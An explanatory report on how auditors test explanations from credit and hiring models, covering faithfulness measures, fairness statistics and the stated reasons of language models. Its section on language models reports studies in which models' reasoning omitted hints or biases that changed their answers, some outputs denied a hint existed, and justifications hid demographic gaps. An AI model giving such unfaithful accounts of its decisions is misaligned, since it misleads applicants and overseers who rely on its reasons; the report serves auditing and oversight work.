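Shanklin and colleagues consider an explanation such as "missed payments" incomplete. It could mean that the missed payments were enough for a refusal, which sufficiency tests, or that the applicant would have done better without them, which comprehensiveness tests. So they do not conclude that one measure is right and the others are faulty. After rewriting eight published measures in a common form, they found that an auditor has to justify three choices.

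The result of a test can depend on the **comparisons**, the altered applications on which the auditor runs the model. In the toy model, suppose one explanation attributes 0.4 to each problem and another attributes 0 to both. If the auditor removes one problem at a time, the score never changes, so the second explanation has a perfect infidelity of 0, against 0.16 for the first. If the auditor also removes both problems together and gives all three changes equal weight, the first explanation does better, with 0.11 against 0.21. The replacement values matter too. Researchers devised sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text, where they could delete words, but an applicant can't have a blank income, so the auditor has to choose a value. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, a paper on neural networks that produce their own explanations, acknowledges that no single definition of a missing input fully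 captures how a model works.

**The assessment rule** defines what the auditor counts as a good response from the model. It could be a large fall in the score, no fall, or a fall of the size the attribution predicted.

**Aggregation** turns the results of many comparisons into one figure. Most measures take an average, but one uses correlation, so attributions exactly twice as large as they should be can still get a perfect score. Averaging again over all applicants can also hide worse explanations for one group.

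An auditor could settle these questions by writing the specific claim into the audit criterion before testing. For example, a denial letter fails the criterion "Correcting the stated reasons would lead to approval" if the application would still be denied after those corrections. Criteria such as "the explanation is faithful" and "the model must be explainable" are too vague to test in this way.

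### A bank's procedure for refusal letters

Shanklin and colleagues tried their approach on a procedure by Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It compares a refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the gap between their scores among factors, as SHAP does, but with a single reference. Related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, count as one factor. With two factors, the model has to run on only four applications. The refusal letter then names the factors with the largest shares.

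Shanklin and colleagues read Regulation B's rules on reasons as requiring faithfulness. They asked whether the law and the letter's purposes could justify the procedure's comparisons, starting with the reference applicant.

Nair and colleagues allow several references, including a typical applicant and the nearest point at which the model would have approved the application. Their own example uses a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone close to the cut-off. A refusal letter should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, and one of the two methods in Regulation B's commentary already uses people who only just passed as the reference. If the reference is a much stronger applicant, the letter might emphasise a weakness that many successful borrowers share.

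Even among people who barely passed, the choice of comparison group can change the reason given in a refusal letter. Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 per cent of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. They kept her record and the model the same but compared her with two different groups. When they used a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the main reason for refusal was her delinquency. When they used those whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average, the main reason was her revolving credit.

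The procedure's treatment of factors that act together is harder to defend. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of credit. Together, these raise her risk score by 4, but either one without the other adds nothing. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 to each factor, so a letter limited to two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. If her credit use had been recorded incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

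Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in the toy model. There, either problem is enough for a refusal, so removing just one has no effect, and this method would attribute the refusal to neither. The law doesn't settle the matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using the procedure must explain why dividing up joint effects should determine what it tells applicants. They leave the procedure's assessment rule and aggregation for future work.

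The procedure also always selects the letter that scores highest on one measure, a variant of the correlation measure. An auditor who used that measure would pass every letter the bank's software calculated correctly, and would learn nothing about whether the letters serve applicants. The case study also assumes that the model alone decides. At the hypothetical lender, a loan officer can refuse someone the model would have approved, and then even a perfect account of the model gives the wrong reasons for the refusal.

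An explanation can also be faithful to a model that is wrong. Sudjianto and Burakov built a simulation in which a short credit history was a good sign for people who used much of their available credit. The standard scorecard value for length of history pointed in the right direction in only 28 per cent of the cases where it mattered. A letter could report that value accurately and still mislead the applicant about what makes people default.

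### Stability under small changes

Two applicants whose incomes differ by a few pounds would expect similar explanations. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested for this similarity in models that predict malnutrition in regions of Madagascar from 83 inputs. They picked 30 test records, added a little random noise to each one ten times, and compared the attributions before and after. A score of 1 means the attributions didn't change.

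| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees, built in sequence) | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 |

All three models separated the categories almost perfectly on test data, so an accurate model can still have unreliable explanations. The dataset had only 253 records, and the figures may not apply to lending.

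The highest stability score in the table, for SHAP on the XGBoost model, is the least reassuring. For some records, SHAP gave every input an importance of zero, and the researchers had to adjust their formula to get a result at all. An explanation that is always blank would be perfectly stable even though it explains nothing. A low score can also mislead, because a model with a sharp cut-off may treat two similar applicants differently, and an accurate explanation would then have to differ too.

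Ralinirina and colleagues average stability and fidelity to produce a "Trust Score". They interpret a fidelity near 1 as a sign that the model relies on the inputs the explanation ranks highest. But their formula gives a value near 1 when removing those inputs barely changes the prediction, which indicates the opposite. An auditor who used the score as published could give higher scores to explanations that name inputs that don't matter.

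Counterfactuals need a separate stability test because people take time to act on them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough (monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold after small changes in her other details, such as turning 34. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice.

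With a complicated model, all of these assumptions can be false even when the original statement is true. To test them, an auditor can raise the balance further, add two years to the applicant's age, vary her income a little, and check whether the model still approves her. Günther and colleagues want lenders to run these tests themselves and report the results on an "explanation card". The advice on their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a new job or another dependant could change the outcome. Even a thorough card describes only the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time she reapplies.

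### Whether people understand the explanation and can use it

None of these tests involves the person who receives the letter. The largest experiment on recipients comes from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 adults online and showed each of them five made-up credit decisions. Two decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. One rested on false data, one relied too heavily on a single factor, and one ignored a relevant factor, an income of £280,000. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

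The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the groups were large enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, next to the average for past applicants. Another saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. For one refused applicant, the first notice listed six items, including her income and credit limit, while the second listed only her four debt collection accounts. A third group saw both kinds of information, and the fourth saw both plus the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

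The first column of figures in the table shows the result for the group that saw all the data, and the other columns show differences from that result in percentage points.

| Outcome | All data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the decisions correctly, on average | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
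| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to use a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important factor and felt more confident, but they were worse at spotting its mistakes. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule leads readers to check whether the lender followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense, though they did not design the experiment to test that idea.

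The explanations of the algorithm's logic were accurate and would have done well on an auditor's test of faithfulness, yet they made people less likely to challenge a bad decision. The size of the effect may not carry over to real refusals. Participants were judging strangers' applications, three of the five decisions were wrong, and "wrong" meant that the decision differed from the researchers' own simplified prediction. Every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether a letter is better than no explanation.

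Smaller studies suggest that no form of explanation suits everyone. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals about loan decisions reported understanding the explanation less well than people who saw feature attributions. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people each received 34 credit refusals tailored to priorities they had expressed in an earlier session. Participants differed in how much change they would accept in a particular input, so the numerically smallest change may be one that a given applicant would never make.

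*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) provides a seven-question survey that auditors can use to measure how far people think an explanation would help them act. The researchers tried it on participants who imagined that a lender had refused them. Such ratings are easy to collect, but the FCA's results suggest that auditors should not rely on them, since confidence and performance moved in opposite directions.

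A stricter test would combine the two kinds of evidence. The auditor could give real letters to a sample of refused applicants, ask them what they would change before reapplying, and run the changed applications through the model. The share approved would reflect both how accurate the letters are and how well applicants understand them. It would not show whether applicants could make those changes in real life.

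## Can the reasons a language model gives be audited?

The lender's model produces a number, and other software or staff turn that number into reasons. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce the decision and the reasons in the same text. An employer can paste in a job description and a CV, ask whether to interview the candidate, and get "No" followed by a fluent paragraph about gaps in her experience. The paragraph resembles a refusal letter, but no procedure like SHAP has calculated the reasons in it from the model's behaviour.

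### Where the reasons come from

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as a likely continuation of everything before it. If the employer asks why the answer was "No", the model runs again on text that now includes the CV, the "No" and the question. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this is a separate computation, which is not guaranteed to use the internal information that drove the decision. The model could therefore list reasons that would fit any rejection of such a CV.

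Many models also generate a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. This text can affect the decision because the model generates the answer as a continuation of it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that models can also keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A yes-or-no decision on a CV may need little reasoning, so an auditor can't assume that the chain of thought affected it.

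### Changing one detail of a CV

Suppose the rejected candidate's CV says she belongs to the alumni network of Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. The auditor replaces Howard with Georgetown, a mostly white university in the same city, changes nothing else and runs the model again. If the answer is now "Yes", the auditor checks whether either set of reasons cites the university.

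| | Reasons cite the university | Reasons leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | They disclose an influence | They omit an influence |
| Decision stays the same | They may overstate its role | No sign of influence on this CV |

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made this swap and others that changed only names and pronouns. Once they added realistic details to the task, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal these gaps.

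One pair of CVs proves little, since a trivial change of wording can also flip an answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) therefore test many pairs and count the flips in each direction, because random flips would split roughly evenly. If 60 of 1,000 candidates got an interview only with Georgetown on their CV and 20 only with Howard, the effect would be 4 percentage points. The researchers then check how often the model's stated reasons in the flipped cases include the factor being tested as a justification.

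One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, it found effects of 3 to 5 percentage points that the models did not mention in their reasons. Five models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and an acceptable one in the approved application. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the sentence about religion changed the decision.

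Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as unmentioned if the reasons cite it in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped cases. They would therefore not list a factor that the reasons left out in two-thirds of those cases. This limit may be sensible for a search across hundreds of possible factors, but an auditor checking the reasons sent to individual applicants would need a stricter one.

The test can prove that a model's reasons leave something out, but it can't prove that they are complete, because the auditor only tries factors that someone has thought of. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard, so the auditor can't check the reasons against a known correct answer either.

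### From planted hints to current models

Researchers developed the test on quiz questions, where they could plant a cause and know it was there. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to the prompts for a set of reasoning tasks. For instance, they arranged the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a pattern, or they attributed an answer to an expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

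In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended this to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that did not acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some outputs even denied that the question contained a hint.

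Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But these figures describe the chain of thought, which users often don't see. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint:

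| Where the hint appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In 92.5 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best record in the first paper, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. An auditor who read the reasoning would conclude that the model usually disclosed the hint, but a job applicant who received only the final answers would learn almost nothing about it. The audit criterion must therefore specify whether it covers the reasoning, the final answer or both.

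An audit must also define what counts as a mention. A search for the word "professor" counts a sentence that dismisses the professor's opinion but misses one that calls the professor "someone knowledgeable". When Young applied three ways of classifying mentions to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Such reasoning may be faithful to the model's computation, but an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs the explanation to name the factor.

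Explanations that a model generates after answering can be even worse. Eftekharizadeh told small open models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When the models were asked for their reasons afterwards, the explanations from three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and those from the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

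Newer and larger models show the same gap, though it varies. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on safety decisions, such as whether to halt a deployment. Changing a report's framing reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but the models' explanations acknowledged the framing in only 20 to 68 per cent of cases. The explanations also emphasised some factors that had little influence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to guess an author's age, then gave them the right answer and asked for an explanation. The model whose explanations described the bias most fluently also made the guesses most affected by it.

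### Reasons that make a checkable claim

Some stated reasons are easier to audit because they make testable predictions. If the model rejects a candidate because her CV "shows no experience with SQL", a language for querying databases, the auditor can first look for SQL in the CV. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of check on small models choosing among films and people in quiz questions. About 32 per cent of the specific objections were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

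If a model objects that a CV doesn't mention SQL, and this is true, the auditor can add a line about SQL and ask again. The auditor should also add an irrelevant line of the same length to a second copy of the CV, since any edit may affect the model's choice. In one of Rastogi's experiments, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. This result did not hold for a second set of models, so a reason that sounds decisive may have had little effect on the choice.

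The auditor can also ask the model for a counterfactual, a changed CV that would have got a "Yes", and test whether the model accepts it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much better at proposing changes that reversed their own answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. This is the most encouraging result for using a model's own explanations, but a successful edit shows only one way to change the decision and doesn't show that the model ignored the candidate's university.

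### A hiring audit from November 2026

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited language models as CV screeners for 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they started with a synthetic CV that had every required qualification, then made 14 variants of it by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. Four open models judged the resulting 210 CVs in six ways: a shortlisting decision, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs and a ranking of four.

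A competent screener should give a lower judgement when three required qualifications are removed. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which each model's average judgement fell.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

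For the software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the weakened CV every time. An employer that used only the yes-or-no answer would not have noticed the difference. The checklists, the closest thing in the experiment to itemised reasons, were also unreliable. MiniMax-M3 detected 26 per cent of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 per cent. Some of the missed changes may not be the models' fault, because human experts who compared the CVs agreed with the intended ranking in only about 80 per cent of their judgements.

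All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, though the order should not matter. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. A rejected candidate could receive accurate comments on her qualifications and never learn that the order of the CVs had decided the outcome.

The researchers tested identity cues by changing only the names. They found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and other surnames. The introduction reports little or no name bias in any model, but an appendix on names associated with US ethnic groups lists 29 significant differences for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none for the other three models. For the same surgeon's CV, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

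Roy and colleagues also checked whether the stated reasons agreed with the CV and the screening rules, a property they call fidelity. When unauthorised requests reversed a decision, the justification had a new error in all 93 cases, compared with 8 of 2,098 cases in which the decision stood. They define fidelity as observable consistency and state that their audit does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. For example, if a CV lacks SQL and the job requires it, a rejection for lack of SQL experience would count as consistent even if the model had rejected the candidate because of her name.

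### Looking inside the model

With access to a model's internals, an auditor can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about different groups and subtracted one average from the other to find patterns associated with race and gender. After they adjusted the activations for each CV to the midpoint between the groups, the gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

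Howard and Georgetown differ in prestige as well as in the race of most of their students, so swapping one for the other leaves the cause of the gap uncertain on its own. Neutralising the race pattern shrank the gap, so race was probably part of the cause. This method works only on models whose activations the auditor can edit, and it slightly reduced some models' scores on a general knowledge test.

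Finding a pattern without editing it is much weaker evidence, because a model may encode that a candidate is a woman without using that information. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives this caution in its proposal for a hiring audit tool, which does not yet exist. Editing a pattern also requires a control. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, editing a pattern linked to the expert's hint clearly affected the output, but editing a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so most of the effect was unrelated to the hint.

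Other tools turn activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe an activation in English and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the score. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. This led staff to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

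The descriptions also contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirm their findings by other means. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the scoring, since a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the activation does. An experiment on a small model in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports their argument. A version of the tool that started from deliberately false descriptions ended up with 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible, yet it recovered 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for the normal version. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat such text as testimony.

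*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three tools of this kind help to explain ordinary behaviour. An AI investigator had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's response. It did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The same kinds of tool had helped investigators find odd behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but such behaviours leave conspicuous traces. With ordinary behaviour, the tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant detail and the response without connecting them. The researchers did not let the investigator edit activations, so the result is not evidence against Karvonen and Marks's method.

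Making a change was the reliable way to learn its effect. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, and renaming two of the code's parameters cut this to 1 in 30. A complete investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2. When an auditor can rerun a hiring system, readable descriptions of activations are therefore best used to find factors to test, and the findings should rest on the test results.

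Those findings apply to the version tested. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained a model to make choices according to set preferences and then asked it what had driven them. Between two points in training, the score for its choices rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while the score for the accuracy of its self-reports rose from about 0.25 to 0.83. An employer that checks only whether an updated model still picks the same candidates could miss a large improvement or decline in how accurately the model explains its choices.

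## How are social responsibility criteria turned into tests?

A lender can give every refused applicant the true reasons for the refusal and still use a model that predicts defaults badly. To check the model's predictions, the auditor needs to know what happened to people after the model scored them.

### Does the system work?

A system is fit for purpose if it does what its owner claims, for the people the owner uses it on. To test the hypothetical lender's model, an auditor could take loans from three years ago and compare the model's estimates of default risk with the outcomes. If about 8 in 100 borrowers with estimates near 8 per cent defaulted, the model was accurate in that range. The auditor would then repeat the comparison for smaller groups, such as borrowers under 25, because a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about young borrowers. The auditor could also try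 a simple rule on the same loans, such as refusing anyone with two missed payments. If the rule predicts defaults equally well, the lender will struggle to justify any harm the model does.

This test leaves out everyone the lender refused, because they had no loan to repay. If the model overestimates the risk of lending to people who change jobs often, the test can't include the refused applicants whose repayments would have shown the error. The lender could approve a small random sample of people just above the cut-off and see who repays, but some will default and the lender will lose money.

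Such tests have a longer history in employment. In 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. The guidelines, as published in the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024), accept three kinds of "validity study". One checks whether scores correlate with job performance, another whether the test resembles the work, as a typing test does for a typist, and the third whether the test measures a trait that matters in the job. Evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using it to rank candidates.

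However, employers have to produce this evidence only if their procedure disadvantages a racial, ethnic or sex group, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines. An employer that rejected applicants by lottery would not have to produce it, since a lottery treats all groups alike, and an auditor who looked only for gaps between groups would also pass the lottery.

Even researchers with unusually good data may be unable to test fitness for purpose. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, the hiring-software firm whose paid audit drew an open letter of protest. Applicants play online games, and a model uses the results to recommend some applicants to the employer. For each position, pymetrics trained the model to distinguish the game results of at least 50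 current employees from those of random people in its database. A high score therefore means someone plays like the current staff, who may or may not be good at the job. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not determine whether the recommendations were good.

### The impact ratio

The usual first test for discrimination needs only the decisions and each person's group. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose an employer's software selects 200 of 500 men and 28 of 100 women:

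- men: 200 ÷ 500 = 40%
- women: 28 ÷ 100 = 28%
- impact ratio for women: 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate for that group. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb for directing its attention to serious gaps, not a legal definition.

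With only 100 women, chance could account for some of the gap. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test that divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

*z* = (0.40 − 0.28) ÷ √[0.38 × 0.62 × (1/500 + 1/100)] = 2.26

Here 0.38 is the selection rate for all 600 applicants, and 0.62 is the rejection rate. A *z* of at least 1.96 is statistically significant by convention, meaning that a gap this large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the software treated men and women alike. So the rates probably differ.

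It is much less certain that the true ratio is below 0.8. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.72/28 + 0.60/200), or 0.169, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.98. If the software had selected four more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, though ten times as much data would remove most of this doubt.

| | 600 applicants | 6,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
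| Men selected | 200 of 500 | 2,000 of 5,000 |
| Women selected | 28 of 100 | 280 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *z* | 2.26 | 7.14 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Is the true ratio below 0.8? | Uncertain | Very probably |

The ratio alone is unreliable in small samples. If 50 men and 10 women applied and each had a 40 per cent chance of selection, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would still fall below 0.8 about a third of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule makes large errors, both flagging fair procedures and missing unfair ones. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but under the guidelines the EEOC would look at a longer period before drawing a conclusion.

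There can also be a serious gap when the ratio is above 0.8. In another of the EEOC's examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent, a ratio of 0.94. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the ban as having an adverse impact.

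The result also depends on which decisions the auditor pools. Across all the pymetrics applications, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. That figure is corrected for testing hundreds of positions, some of which would fail by chance; uncorrected, it is 17.6 per cent. Pooling can hide even extreme gaps. Software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

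About 60 per cent of the applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers left them out. An auditor could instead infer race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses can bias the result, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. In simulations, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) found that for small groups, the error from having too few people will probably be larger than the bias from uncertain labels. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for more records. When *Access Denied* (2025) cut its audit samples by 70 per cent, the share of fairness estimates that stayed within the full audit's confidence interval fell from 100 to 68 per cent.

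### Error rates and calibration

The impact ratio takes no account of whether the system selected the right people. Other measures do. Imagine that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the lender, and that 40 in group A and 20 in group B would default if they got a loan. (Real default rates are much lower, but these numbers are easier to follow.)

**Equal error rates** require the lender to have the same false refusal rate and the same missed default rate in both groups. The false refusal rate is the share refused among people who would have repaid, and the missed default rate is the share approved among people who would default.

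**Calibration** requires a given estimate to mean the same thing in both groups. If the model sorts people only into "refuse" and "approve", the share of refused people who are future defaulters must be the same in groups A and B, and so must the share of approved people who are future defaulters.

The table compares three possible models.

| | Calibrated model | Equal-error model | Perfect model |
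|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in A | 36 defaulters, 24 repayers | 32 defaulters, 12 repayers | 40 defaulters |
| Refused in B | 12 defaulters, 8 repayers | 16 defaulters, 16 repayers | 20 defaulters |
| Defaulters among the refused | A 60%, B 60% | A 73%, B 50% | A 100%, B 100% |
| Defaulters among the approved | A 10%, B 10% | A 14%, B 6% | A 0%, B 0% |
| False refusal rate | A 40%, B 10% | A 20%, B 20% | A 0%, B 0% |
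| Missed default rate | A 10%, B 40% | A 20%, B 20% | A 0%, B 0% |
| Approval rate | A 40%, B 80% | A 56%, B 68% | A 60%, B 80% |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

With the calibrated model, the same share of refused applicants would have repaid in both groups, but applicants who would repay are four times as likely to be refused if they are in group A. The equal-error model removes that difference, but half the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, compared with about a quarter in group A. The perfect model makes no mistakes but still fails the four-fifths rule, because a smaller share of group A would repay.

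A short calculation shows why no adjustment can fix this. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *t* the share of its defaulters whom the lender refuses, and *v* the share of refused people who would default. For every 100 applicants, the lender refuses 100*pt* defaulters and 100*pt*(1 − *v*)/*v* repayers. Dividing the refused repayers by all 100(1 − *p*) repayers gives:

false refusal rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × *t*

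If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false refusal rates must also differ, unless the model refuses no repayers (*v* = 1) or no defaulters (*t* = 0). A real lender will not have either kind of model.

ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe, which sold the reoffending score, arose from this conflict. Northpointe responded to ProPublica's finding about wrongly flagged Black defendants by saying that similar shares of the Black and white defendants flagged by the score went on to reoffend. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

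The choice of fairness measure determines whom the test protects. Equal false refusal rates protect reliable applicants in the group with more defaults. Calibration protects the lender and people who need an estimate to mean the same thing for everyone. Equal approval rates make most sense to someone who thinks past injustice, or the high interest lenders charge one group, caused the difference in default rates. An auditor can calculate all of these measures, but the audit criterion has to specify one and give the reason for choosing it.

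The available evidence also limits the choice. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the "equal opportunity difference", which is the difference between groups in the percentage of deserving people who are selected. For the calibrated model it is 60 − 90, or −30 percentage points. But calculating it requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, which lenders rarely know.

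### Criteria that resist a single number

In *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis that compared 14 audit frameworks, Sewandono (2023) found that monitoring dashboards could cover the technical parts of an audit but were inadequate for subjects such as human oversight and societal well-being. For those subjects, auditors need to rely mainly on people, as well as on other records.

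Contestability is the chance to challenge a decision and get it corrected. Suppose that 40 of a lender's 1,000 refused applicants asked for a review, and loan officers reversed 10 refusals. Complaint records would show how long each review took and which mistakes recur, but not whether the other 960 applicants accepted the decision, gave up or never knew that they could complain. An auditor could ask an experienced officer to re-examine 100 of those 960 cases. If 20 of the refusals were wrong, the low number of complaints would suggest that many people with good grounds for a review were not asking for one.

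Records of human oversight are just as ambiguous. If officers overrule only 1 per cent of refusals, the model may be excellent, or the officers may be accepting whatever it produces. The auditor can put files with known errors, such as an income with a missing digit, into the officers' normal work and count how many they catch. Officers who know about the test will probably be more careful than usual, and catching typing errors does not prove that they would notice an unfair pattern.

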